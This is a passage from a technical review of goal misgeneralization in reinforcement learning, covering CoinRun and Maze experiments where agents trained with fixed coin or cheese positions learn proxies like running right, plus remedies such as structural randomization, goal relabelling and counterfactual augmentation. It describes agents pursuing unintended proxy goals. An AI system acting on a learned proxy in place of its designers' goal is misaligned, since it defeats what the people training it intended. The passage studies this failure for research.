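Choosing the ranges for so many parameters by hand is laborious. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated it with an algorithm called automatic domain randomization, which works as follows when it trains a policy:

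1. Each parameter starts at a single calibrated value, so its range has no width.
2. The algorithm draws a level at random from the current ranges, but sets one parameter to the lower or upper end of its range.
3. It records how many goals the policy achieves in that level.
4. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, the end moves outward by a fixed step, and if it is below a lower threshold, the end moves back.

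They measure how far the ranges have spread with

H = (1/d) Σᵢ ln(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ),

where d is the number of parameters and φᵢᴸ and φᵢᴴ are the two ends of the i-th range. Doubling every range adds ln 2, or about 0.69. The policy gathered roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience and could then manipulate a Rubik's cube with a real robot hand.

In both of these projects the goal varied as well. The puck had a new random target in every episode, and the hand received a new random goal, such as a quarter turn of the top face, each time it completed the last one. The policy received the goal as an input, so it had no fixed place to mistake for the goal. But neither team trained a version with a fixed goal for comparison, and the arm that failed every trial had also trained with random targets. Random physics fixed a capability failure in these robots, but they are not evidence that it also prevents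 wrong goals.

### More levels of the same kind

In games, the main structural remedy has been to train on more levels. Cobbe and colleagues measured how many CoinRun requires. They trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on a new level in every episode, which came to about 2 million levels. They repeated everything five times, with a small network of three convolutional layers and with a deeper one. These are some of the results, as percentages of levels solved:

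| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| New level every episode | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels and failed a third of the new ones. The deeper network needed several thousand training levels before it did as well on new levels as on the ones it had trained on. The small network never solved more than 90% of new levels, so some of its failures were not caused by a lack of variety in training.

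Cobbe and colleagues also tested image augmentation, in the form of randomly coloured rectangles, on a fixed set of 500 levels. It helped, as did batch normalization, which rescales the activity inside the network, and a penalty on large weights. Combining all three worked only slightly better than using the best one alone, and they suspect that the three methods address similar causes of overfitting. Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of these, though those agents also trained for twice as many steps.

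The table is good evidence that variety prevents memorization, but it doesn't isolate the effect of structure, since appearance varies along with layout. It also isn't evidence about goals, because the coin was at the far right in all 2 million levels.

CoinRun-Platforms, a second game in the same paper, places several coins on random platforms. The agent gets 1 point for each coin and 9 more for collecting them all. Running to the right end earns little, and agents sometimes have to retrace their steps. Agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 in training and 2.2 on new levels, while agents given a new level every episode scored 16.0 and 15.9. Agents can evidently learn from images to seek out coins when the level generator makes it necessary. These agents had a memory and trained for 2 billion steps, so they aren't directly comparable with the CoinRun agents, but their scores make it unlikely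 that coins are too hard to detect.

### Variety at the level of objects

The diversity hypothesis is one proposed explanation for why rearranging platforms and enemies would change what a network learns. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that responds to something in the image, and it is interpretable if a person can tell what it responds to. According to the hypothesis, interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is diverse enough at that level.

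The idea came from studying a network that solved about 99.5% of CoinRun levels. Almost all of its interpretable features were in one layer, where they responded to coins, saws and enemies. The level generator rearranges these kinds of objects. Their colours and edges vary little because the game uses only a few fixed drawings, and the network seemed to have memorized small pixel patterns that identify them.

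The test used 14 networks, two for each of seven training sets that ranged from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two researchers independently rated eight features of each network. They checked whether a feature kept responding to the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. Averaged over networks and raters, 20% of features were interpretable with 100 training levels, 14% with 1,000, 68% with 10,000 and 84% with 100,000. Success on unseen levels rose from 63% to 99% over the same range. With 100 levels, the value estimate climbed smoothly through each episode, as if the network had memorized how long each level takes. Its features picked out background objects.

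The ratings were subjective and varied a lot. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could also partly guess the number of levels from the shape of the value curves, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The researchers regard the hypothesis as far from proven. One difficulty is that varying the images' appearance made no noticeable difference. They had retrained the network with randomly generated drawings and with noise in the images, hoping to make its features easier to visualize. They concluded that diversity may matter only relative to what the task requires.

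In a later, harder test of the original network, the coin was placed away from the end of the level. The network had a feature that responded to coins, and its critic assigned them positive value, but the agent still ran past the coin to the end unless it happened to run into it on the way. A network can therefore recognize an object that earns reward without making it the goal. The agent's error involved the coin's position relative to the end of the level, which the generator had never varied, although it had varied the arrangement of most objects.

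### Moving the coin

The most direct test of the structural view is to move the coin in some of the training levels and change nothing else. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents that differed only in how often the coin was in a random place, then counted how often each agent missed a randomly placed coin but still reached the end of the level. This happened often when the coin was always at the end in training, and much less often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Larger shares reduced it further. If this experiment used the paper's standard set of 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels.

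An agent that ignores coins will still collect some, because a randomly placed coin sometimes lies on its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often such an agent would pick up the coin. Even the agent that had only trained with coins at the end missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline implies, so the coin apparently attracted it a little.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory and nearly 100 million training levels, and averaged the results over ten training runs per condition. The fixed-coin agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so it had no measurable attraction to the coin in this set-up. The two results differ in degree, perhaps because of the algorithm or the memory, but in both cases running to the end explains most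 of what the agent did. Videos on the paper's companion website show the agent running to the end and staying there until time runs out, without earning any reward.

Shah and colleagues placed the coin near the end of every level instead of anywhere in a few levels. They spread its positions over the rightmost 20% of the level in steps of 10% of the level's length, so the coin would have stood only 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along. This training was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere, even in the left half, where no coin had appeared during training. The result suggests that the agent had learned to pursue the coin itself rather than go to places where coins usually appear.

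These experiments are the strongest evidence for structural randomization. The fixed-coin agents had trained on an enormous variety of platforms, obstacles and backgrounds, and they played competently on levels they had never encountered, but they still did not learn the right goal. As Langosco and colleagues put it, "diversity of a different sort is needed". Varying the coin's placement, the one relation that the generator had kept constant, made the difference, even though their version varied it in only a small fraction of the levels. Since the agents in each series differed only in where the coin could be, it is hard to credit the improvement to anything else.

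The same experiments can't show that image augmentation would have failed, because neither team compared it with structural randomization. Langosco and colleagues list no crops, colour jitter or random filters in their training settings, and Shah and colleagues describe none either. The game's own visual themes are a poor substitute, since there are only a few dozen backgrounds and they don't change during a level. An agent trained with a fixed coin and heavy augmentation might have run past the coin just as often, or it might have relied less on the wall and more on the coin.

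### The wall and the direction

"Reach the end of the level" only roughly describes what the fixed-coin agent learned. Langosco and colleagues examined its critic and actor separately. They first compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage. Saliency maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

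They then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had learned to seek what the critic valued, the agent should have stopped at the wall or turned back to it after passing through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through, even though the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had therefore learned to move right rather than to seek the wall, which the critic had learned to value.

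One gap in the training set allowed the agent to learn at least two proxies, so a change to the levels that corrects one may leave the other in place. Suppose a designer had noticed only the critic's mistake and added levels with tall walls in the middle and the coin still at the far right. Those levels should teach the critic that walls aren't valuable in themselves, but an actor that always moves right would still collect every coin. Moving the coin away from the end exposes both proxies at once. It is the safer change because it varies the position of the rewarded object, so the designer doesn't have to guess which correlated feature the agent has learned to pursue.

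### Cheese near the corner

In Maze, the same remedy worked more gradually. Agents trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner run to that corner even when the cheese is somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was by then often not in the corner, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising.

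This result is less surprising because following the proxy in Maze barely reduces the agent's reward. An agent that first heads for the upper right and then turns toward the cheese will find it in every training maze, at worst after a detour. Training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a detour of 30 steps lowers the value of the reward by only about 3%, since 1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.03. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin and waits at the end of the level loses the whole reward. This difference probably helps explain why a strip of 20% was enough in CoinRun while a small region was not enough in Maze, though the two experiments also used different algorithms and networks.

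A level in which the proxy goal points to the wrong place is therefore useful only if the agent loses something by following the proxy.

### When nothing moves

Features other than position can also accompany a reward. In a third experiment, Langosco and colleagues adapted the Procgen game Heist into a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key, while keys are worth nothing in themselves. Keys and chests appear in random places, so no location can serve as a proxy. In training, there are twice as many chests as keys, so every key can open a chest and an agent that gathers as many keys as it can will do well. In the test, there are twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys are useless.

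The agent made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen, and left the remaining chests closed. The ratio of keys to chests in training had misled it. Changing the layout of the maze doesn't change that ratio. If the structural view is right, training on mazes with more keys than chests would help, but Langosco and colleagues did not train on such mazes.

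Shah and colleagues tested the corresponding remedy in a small grid world. The agent gets 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. A shield destroys the monster that runs into it, but picking up a shield earns nothing. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In 200-step test episodes, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples long after the monsters were gone. Lengthening the training episodes to 100 steps, with no change to the layout, rules or images, gave agents experience of the period after the last monster was gone. These agents behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

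Even the short episodes contained some evidence about the real goal, since the agents occasionally got points for eating apples and never got any for a shield. That was enough in principle to tell the two goals apart, but not in practice, because an agent that overrated shields still did well in those 25 steps. The cheese near the corner is a similar case.

In all these examples, the researchers knew or suspected the proxy before they chose what to vary. Shah and colleagues also describe an agent whose designers had not planned for a proxy. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, among randomly generated obstacles. In training, an expert partner often showed it the right order. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a partner that always went to a wrong sphere next, the agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent that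 moves at random. The agent's observations included its past rewards, so it could have noticed that it was losing points.

The order and the obstacles had varied in training, but the partner had always been reliable. The agent's developers suggest training with a wider range of partners, which is an obvious choice once someone has tried an unreliable one. According to Shah and colleagues, a core difficulty of the whole approach is that designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity before deployment, which they often fail to do even in image classification.

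## The case for adding structural variety through data

Moving the coin in the simulator requires access to the level generator. A third view holds that a team without that access, which may have only recordings of past play or a simulator it can't edit, can often alter the stored experience instead. What an agent can learn depends much more on which variable changes than on whether someone changes it in a simulator or in the data.

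Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, come close to stating this view in general form. They treat several techniques as one operation, which replaces some variables in a recorded step with other values they could have had. Image augmentation replaces visual features such as textures, while other techniques replace the agent's goal or the position of an object. By this account, applying a colour filter and moving a coin differ in what they replace, and the first is usually done in data and the second in a simulator just for convenience.

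A recorded step, or transition, has four parts: the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. Ordinary image augmentation alters how s and s′ look and keeps a and r. A structural augmentation may alter all four, so it needs a test of validity that allows the right action to change. Corrado and Hanna (2024), in *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates*, provide one. A transition is valid if the environment could produce it:

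p(s′ | s, a) > 0 and r = r(s, a).

An augmentation is "dynamics-invariant" if it turns every valid transition into another valid one. Random convolutions are not dynamics-invariant because they produce frames that no game draws. The action in a transition doesn't have to be a good one, so an augmentation can turn one clumsy move into another as long as the new move has the right consequences.

### A maze and its mirror image

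For example, a 5-by-5 maze might always have the cheese in the top right corner, which is (5, 5) if columns are counted from the left and rows from the bottom. The mouse steps right from (4, 5) and gets a reward of 10. Mirroring this transition means moving each column x to 6 − x, flipping the walls in the same way, and swapping the left and right actions.

| | Recorded | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|
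| Mouse before the step | (4, 5) | (2, 5) |
| Cheese | (5, 5) | (1, 5) |
| Action | right | left |
| Mouse after the step | (5, 5) | (1, 5) |
| Reward | 10 | 10 |

Without the swap, the mouse would step right and land one cell to the left, which can't happen in the game.

The rule "go to the top right" fits all the recorded mazes but leads away from the cheese in the mirrored ones, while "go to the corner that holds the cheese" fits both. In a simplified critic like the one for CoinRun, the mirrored mazes would force the weight for the top right corner to 0, just as moving the coin does to the weight for the wall. But a critic with a weight for corners in general could still satisfy w_cheese + w_corner = 10 in both sets. Flipping the mazes top to bottom as well would put cheese in all four corners but never in the middle, because flips can only move it from one corner to another.

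DrAC's penalties, which make the policy give the same output for an image and its altered copy, would be wrong here. The output has to change along with the image, a property called equivariance:

π(left | mirrored s) = π(right | s).

Simply flipping the picture also leaves a loophole if the drawing of the mouse is lopsided. The network could detect flipped frames and learn to go top right in normal frames and top left in flipped ones. Redrawing the mirrored maze with the normal mouse would prevent this, but that requires a renderer.

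Learning from altered records also requires an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. PPO is on-policy, but it could still train on mirrored mazes if a small program between the game and the agent flipped each frame and swapped the left and right buttons. Such a program could count as a new environment or as data augmentation, but the label would not change what the agent learns.

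*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on robot policies that learn by imitating demonstrations, without any reward. When two objects swapped places, a simulated arm often repeated the movement it had learned for the old arrangement. Chen and colleagues therefore mirrored the scene and the arm's path, with added shifts in some tasks, and kept the instruction the same. They replayed each new path in the simulator and kept only the successful ones. Average success after a swap rose from 36% to 56% across four sets of tasks, and to 59% when each training update also paired a demonstration with its altered version.

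In one set of tasks, mirroring scenes front to back cut success in ordinary scenes from 94% to 24%. The required movement had changed, but the main landmarks stayed in much the same part of the image, so the policy had little information for choosing between the two movements. A left-right mirror or an added shift solved this. The benefit also depended on what the instruction changed. When it named a new destination, the arm wrongly completed the old placement in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29. When it named a different object, the arm still picked up the bowl, because all the training instructions in that set were about a bowl.

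On a real arm, the same team varied the layout by physically rearranging the table. A policy trained on 400 demonstrations from a single layout succeeded at unseen positions in 3 of 40 trials, while one trained on 400 demonstrations across four layouts succeeded in 30 of 40. The same kind of change helped whether it came from a transformation or from moving real objects, as the third view would predict. *MirrorDuo* (2026) also mirrors camera images together with the robot's actions and its readings of its own position, and reports that policies carry over to mirrored set-ups with little or no extra data from the opposite side.

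### Coverage matters more than success

Corrado and Hanna studied why such augmentations help. In their simplest task, an agent must reach a random goal on a plane. The algorithm can turn one recorded move into many by relocating the agent or by rotating the agent and the goal together. Doubling the data by relocating the agent worked nearly as well as collecting eight times as much real experience. In four simulated robot-arm tasks, they replaced the recorded target with a random one and recomputed the reward. This roughly halved the experience the agent needed in the pushing task, but adding the same amount of real data generally worked as well or better.

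Altered data could help because it covers more combinations of states and actions, or because it contains more successes. To separate these explanations, Corrado and Hanna ran a version in which no altered transition contained a success. In the tasks of sliding, picking up and flipping an object, this version did as well as the unrestricted one, so coverage alone explained the benefit. In the pushing task and the task on a two-dimensional plane, it gave only part of the benefit. Very high shares of successes slowed learning in several tasks.

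The number of updates per altered transition strongly affected learning. The agent that had to pick up an object reached 100% success with one update for every 16 altered transitions, but learned nothing with one for every two.

In an appendix, they trained the pushing, sliding and picking agents on targets from one quarter of the range and tested them on the full range. Altered data improved generalization, and coverage again accounted for most of the gain. This is unsurprising if the replacement targets came from the full range, because the altered data would have included targets from the other three quarters. These agents also receive the target as an input, so the experiments can't show whether altered data would stop an agent from pursuing a wrong goal of its own.

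The method depends on how well the designer knows the environment. Reflecting a simulated four-legged robot front to back turns a step forward into a step backward, so the reward term for forward progress has to change sign. In a widely used simulated walker, the friction was 1.9 for the left foot and 0.9 for the right. Corrado and Hanna assumed this was a typo and corrected it, because otherwise the reflected data would have been invalid.

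### Goals chosen in hindsight

Replacing a recorded goal with another is called goal relabelling, and its most common form is hindsight experience replay. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, introduced it for tasks in which the reward only distinguishes success from failure. They give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns little from this, but the same shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right. The method works as follows:

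1. The agent receives a goal g as an input, plays an episode and stores every transition.
2. The algorithm picks another goal g′ that the agent happened to achieve, such as the place where the puck stopped.
3. It recomputes the reward for g′ and stores a second copy of the transitions with the new goal and reward.
4. An off-policy algorithm trains on both copies.

Suppose the target is 50 cm away and the puck stops at 70 cm. The reward is 0 at each step when the puck is at the target and −1 otherwise. The original copy contains only −1s. In the second copy the target is at 70 cm, so the last step has a reward of 0 and the algorithm has an example of success.

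On three simulated tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck and lifting a box to a point in the air), the same learning algorithm solved none without relabelling and nearly mastered all of them with it. Relabelling also helped when the target was in the same place in every episode, a case that resembles CoinRun with a fixed coin. A policy that ignores its goal input and always pushes to the usual spot fits the original episodes but fails in the relabelled ones, where the target is elsewhere. Relabelling therefore adds data that separate the goal from its usual location. The fixed-target experiment measured success only at the usual target, so it didn't test whether the agents would have followed a target that moved.

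Relabelling requires the goal to be a separate input that doesn't affect how the world responds to actions. The algorithm must also be able to find a goal that a given state fulfils and to compute the reward for any state and goal. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) describes this last requirement as oracle access to the reward function. CoinRun doesn't provide the goal as a separate input. The only sign of the goal is a coin in the picture, so to relabel an episode that ended beside a crate, the algorithm would have to draw a coin there. Relabelling also applies the designer's definition of success to new cases, so if that definition is wrong, the relabelled data will be wrong too.

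It also does not prepare an agent for errors in perception. When Andrychowicz and colleagues put the lifting policy on a real robot, it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials because of small errors in the estimated position of the box. After retraining with random noise in the observations, which fixed a different problem from the other augmentation, it succeeded in all 5.

### Recombining objects

Pitis and colleagues go further and combine parts of different episodes. In billiards, any two balls may collide at some point, but at most moments they are far apart and move independently. If one recording shows a red ball rolling left and another shows a blue ball rolling up, a combined scene with both movements is physically possible as long as the balls don't meet. The algorithm builds such scenes from two recorded transitions:

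1. It works out which objects influence each other in each transition.
2. It picks an object, or a group of objects, that is independent of the rest in both.
3. It copies that object's state and next state from the second transition into the first, along with any action that belongs to it.
4. It checks whether the object would still be independent in the new scene, and discards the scene if not.

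The reward then has to be recomputed for the new scene. Recombining n recorded transitions, each with m independent parts, gives up to nᵐ scenes, so 100 recordings of three independent objects could give up to a million.

In a version of Pong where agents learned only from stored data, 25,000 real transitions gave a success rate of 13.2%, and adding an equal number of recombined ones raised it to 43.8%. With 250,000 real transitions, the success rate rose less, from 78.2% to 87.8% at the best ratio of recombined to real data. Recombination also roughly halved the experience that agents with hindsight replay needed in two robot tasks. In those tasks, Pitis and colleagues simply treated objects more than 10 cm apart as independent.

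The method needs a state already divided into objects, a reliable test of independence and a reward function, which the Pong agents learned from data. The physics must also be the same in both recordings. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one of them icy. Within each room, a robot's movement doesn't depend on variation in the floor, but movements recorded in one room would be wrong in the other.

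Recombination can only reuse values that occur in the data. If all the mazes have the same size and the cheese is always in the top right, there is no other cheese position to copy. CoinRun levels are more promising if they differ in length. Suppose the coin is at position 40 in a level that ends at 40. Copying it into a level that ends at 60 leaves it 20 positions before the end, where the standard generator never puts it. The algorithm would still have to treat the coin as a separate object and check that position 40 isn't inside a platform. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation* also warns that if the model of what is independent fits badly, the agent may come to pursue badly formed, imagined goals. For camera images, where nobody supplies a list of objects, *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) describes cutting objects out and pasting them into other scenes.

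### Losing a colour cue by wandering

In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) removed a visual shortcut without altering any image. Their example is a small cross-shaped grid with extra passages connecting the ends of neighbouring arms. The agent starts at the end of one arm and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starting arm.

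Suppose the blue level starts at the top. A trained agent goes straight down, so in its experience the best action on a blue background is always "down". It can learn the right action for each level from the colour alone. If the agent also uses the passages to visit the other arms, it will see blue backgrounds where the best action is left, right or up. If it spends equal time on each arm, each of the four actions is best on a blue background a quarter of the time, so the colour no longer predicts the best action, but the agent's position still does.

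Across 100 training runs, agents trained with PPO solved all four training levels but often failed on a white background. Agents that explored more widely learned more slowly, but they performed about as well in training by the end and did much better on the white background. The paper calls this effect implicit data augmentation, because the states from the other three levels serve as recoloured versions of the states in the first, without anyone having to specify that colour is irrelevant.

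Weltevrede and colleagues demonstrate a drawback of exploration in Four Rooms, a grid world with doorways between rooms. Adding random moves to an agent's stored experience slightly improved its results in new levels but made its value estimates less accurate. Random moves often lead to places where the algorithm has little experience, so the next-state estimates it learns from are poor, and these errors can create new false correlations.

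Their method, Explore-Go, is meant to add variety without the errors. At the start of each training episode, the agent ignores the reward and explores for a random number of steps, up to a maximum. Wherever it ends up becomes its new starting point, and the main policy trains only on what happens afterwards. In Four Rooms, with 200 training levels and 200 test levels that had different doorways and goal positions, Explore-Go improved test results for both PPO and DQN, an off-policy algorithm. An agent that kept exploring throughout training covered more of the environment but had less accurate values and generalized less well. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy.

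Explore-Go also helped in a first-person maze built on the video game *Doom*, with 4 goal positions in training and 14 in testing. In two simulated control tasks where agents received numbers instead of images, the advantage was slight and may have been due to chance. Most of the tasks required the agent to reach a particular state, so there is less evidence for other kinds of task.

Exploration is a limited remedy for wrong goals because it can only vary what the agent is able to change. It can take the agent to another arm of the cross, but a CoinRun character can't move the coin, which is at the far right of a standard level wherever the character starts. More exploration in CoinRun would break some visual shortcuts, but "go right" would work as well as before.

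### Moved coins without rewards

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used *CoinRun* to test whether levels with moved coins help even without rewards. They first trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Their own agent, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), also began with rewarded training on ordinary levels. It then moved mainly right through 50 levels with randomly placed coins, receiving no reward, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps.

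ACE compared these images with its earlier experience and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and the other for getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For the full version, a person looked at one typical image for each candidate and picked the correct candidate. The agent then trained for 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

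| Agent | Information about moved coins | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | None | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | Levels without rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE | Levels without rewards, plus one human choice | 71.70% |

The first row is the baseline, showing how often an agent gets the coin merely by passing it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the standard agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points over the random agent may only mean that it avoids monsters and holes better. ACE leads the random agent by 16.20 points and the prudent version leads it by 9.92. With 50,000 test levels, the random choice of levels would shift each figure by only about 0.2 points. Armstrong and colleagues also show a level in which the standard agent keeps jumping against the end wall while ACE turns back for the coin.

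It is much harder to tell why ACE works. The paper calls the algorithm proprietary and doesn't explain the most important step, how it derives two reward functions from the images. Others therefore can't reproduce the result from the description or check how much the method was tailored to CoinRun. The paper gives one success rate per agent and mentions no repeated training runs. It also lacks a comparison with an agent that received true rewards in the same moved-coin levels, so readers can't tell how much of the remaining 28% comes from pursuing the wrong goal and how much from dying on the way. The title's claim of "solving" goal misgeneralization is too strong for a single game and a method that outsiders can't inspect.

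The idea is still plausible, and it reduces designers' need to guess in advance what to vary. If an agent encounters moved coins after deployment, the new images can show that two explanations of its past rewards now conflict, even if no one planned for the change, but not which explanation the designer intended. In this experiment, a person settled that with a single choice, and the prudent agent, which acted without that choice, got the coin 6 percentage points less often.

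## Can changing only the image separate the goal from its proxy?

Recolouring or cropping a frame of CoinRun doesn't move the coin. It could still keep an agent from learning the wrong goal, but only under a specific condition. Here, a training level is called "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy goal in it earns less than the maximum true reward.

1. Suppose no training level is distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy then earns the highest possible reward throughout training.
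2. Suppose this policy chooses its actions from certain features z(o) of the image o, so that π(a|o) = h(a|z(o)).
3. Suppose the augmentation f leaves those features intact, so that z(f(o)) = z(o). The policy then acts on the altered frame exactly as it does on the original, π(a|f(o)) = π(a|o).
4. DrAC's penalties for reacting differently to the two frames are then zero, as long as the critic also uses only features that survive. What remains is the ordinary PPO objective, which this policy already maximizes.

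Methods without penalties lead to the same result. If the agent plays on altered frames, as in network randomization, the proxy policy takes the same actions and collects the same reward as it would on the original frames. If the altered frame is used directly to compute PPO's probability ratio, as in RAD, the ratio stays correct because the proxy policy gives the action the same probability on the original and altered frames.

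The proxy policy therefore remains optimal, however many altered frames the agent trains on. An augmentation can rule out a proxy only by disrupting a feature that the proxy policy relies on. Raileanu and colleagues apply the optimality-invariance condition to the agent's own policy and value function. A policy that runs past every moved coin can meet this condition as well as one that collects them.

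### Running right, finding the corner, seeking yellow

The easiest case is colour jitter applied to an agent that has learned to "run right". The agent's direction doesn't depend on the image, so there is no colour cue for direction that jitter could disrupt. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early write-up of the CoinRun experiments, calls this an action-space proxy, meaning that the agent has replaced the reward with a simple rule about its own actions rather than a simple feature of its input. The agent does need the image to time its jumps, but so does an agent that seeks the coin, and an augmentation that makes saws and chasms unrecognizable would help neither.

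Cropping the image doesn't separate the goal from its proxy either. *Network Randomization* notes that CoinRun keeps the character in the centre of the view. A crop shifts the character, the platforms and the obstacles by the same number of pixels, so the distance to the next saw is unchanged and the coin is still to the right.

Flipping the image favors the proxy over the intended goal unless the designer also swaps the left and right actions, as in the mirrored mazes. Suppose the coin comes into view on the right. In the flipped frame it is on the left, but DrAC still penalizes the policy for doing anything other than going right. A policy that heads for the coin would go left and be penalized, while one that always goes right would not. UCB-DrAC can choose flips as one of its eight transformations, and it chooses by training return, which doesn't indicate which goal an agent has learned.

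In Maze, "go to the top-right corner" can mean going to the maze's corner or to a fixed position in the image, and image shifts affect only the second rule. Suppose the mouse is at column 20 and row 40 of the image, counting rows from the top, and the maze's top-right corner is at column 56 and row 8. The corner is then 36 pixels to the right of the mouse and 32 up. Shifting the image 4 pixels to the right and 3 up moves the mouse to (24, 37) and the corner to (60, 5), which is still 36 to the right and 32 up. A policy that finds the corner relative to the mouse, or by following the outer walls, still works, but one that heads for pixel (56, 8) now aims slightly below and to the left of the corner, and a large enough shift would make it fail.

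Shifts can therefore remove a shortcut based on absolute screen position. *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization* (Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen, 2018) describes a game in which a rectangle moves along a floor and has to jump at exactly the right distance from an obstacle. The floor height and the obstacle's position vary, giving 1,271 tasks. Agents trained on 6 of them solved all 6 but only 36 of the other 1,265. An agent can pass the training tasks by recognizing each one and memorizing the pixel at which to jump. The researchers then placed the 60-by-60-pixel game at a random spot inside a larger black screen in each episode, and the best agent solved 1,263 of the 1,265 unseen tasks.

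This is the strongest result for augmentation, since the agent learned a new spatial rule from six tasks with no change to the game. But the shortcut concerned when to jump, not what to pursue. Shifting the frame made absolute position unreliable but left relative position intact, and the proxy in the fixed-cheese mazes depends on relative position. A crop that cut off the corner would also cut off the cheese, because they are in the same place during training.

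By contrast, colour jitter does separate the goal from the proxy "seek yellow", because the proxy relies on colour and jitter changes it. Suppose the agent has to reach a yellow line. If jitter turns the line blue in some frames, a policy that heads for yellow things has no target in those frames and either loses reward or incurs a penalty, so "seek yellow" is no longer an optimum.

The jitter has to be strong enough to break the rule "seek yellow", which still works if bright yellow only shifts to a slightly greenish yellow. A random convolution can break that rule, but it recolours the whole image consistently, so a rule such as "go to the thing whose colour differs from the walls" may survive.

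### Which optimum training finds

The argument so far concerns which policies are optimal. There are usually several, and augmentation could still influence which one an agent learns.

The simplified CoinRun critic from earlier, for which training requires w_coin + w_wall = 2, makes this concrete. Now add DrAC's value penalty. Suppose the altered frame hides the coin from the critic in a share p_coin of cases and the wall in a share p_wall, but never both at once. With coin and wall in view, the expected penalty is

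G_V = p_coin · w_coin² + p_wall · w_wall².

If the augmentation hides neither, the penalty is zero for every pair of weights and the choice is as open as before. If it sometimes hides the wall but never the coin, the only pair without a penalty is (2, 0), and the critic values the coin alone. If it hides both some of the time, the penalty is smallest at

w_coin = 2 · p_wall / (p_coin + p_wall).

A cutout box can cover a small coin more easily than a tall wall. With invented values of 0.3 for the coin and 0.1 for the wall, w_coin is 0.5 and w_wall is 1.5, so augmentation favours the wall. Real networks don't simply add two separate features, but the example illustrates that the penalty favours whichever feature the transformation disturbs less, which may not be the one the designer cares about.

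Work on image classifiers supports the idea that augmentation changes what a network learns first. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, argue that augmentation mainly makes some features easier to learn and others harder. In their example, a network meant to detect cows learns to detect grass instead. Blurring the images weakens the fine texture of the grass, which makes the network more likely to learn the cow's shape. They proved a version of this for a small two-layer network, under strong assumptions about the data. Without augmentation, the network learned only the common useful features and fitted the remaining examples by memorizing noise. With augmentation that balanced the useful features, it learned all of them.

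In one experiment, Shen and colleagues added a spurious cue to images and moved it at random by up to 2 pixels in each pass through the data. This made the cue hard to learn and significantly improved test performance, even though no other pixels changed. A network can therefore stop relying on a cue that is still in the image. But the researchers knew which pixels were spurious and moved only those, which an ordinary crop can't do.

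Standard augmentation can also make a model rely more on the wrong cue. *ModelDiff* (2022) compared image classifiers trained with and without horizontal flips and random crops. With these augmentations, the classifiers relied more on spider webs to recognize spiders and on polka dots to recognize salamanders. Neither paper involves an agent or reward, so they show only that augmentation can change how much a model relies on each of two cues, and that the change isn't always an improvement. For "run right", there is even reason to expect the worse outcome, because moving in a fixed direction doesn't depend on the image and is therefore the most reliable rule available when the images are unreliable.

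### A yellow gem or a red line

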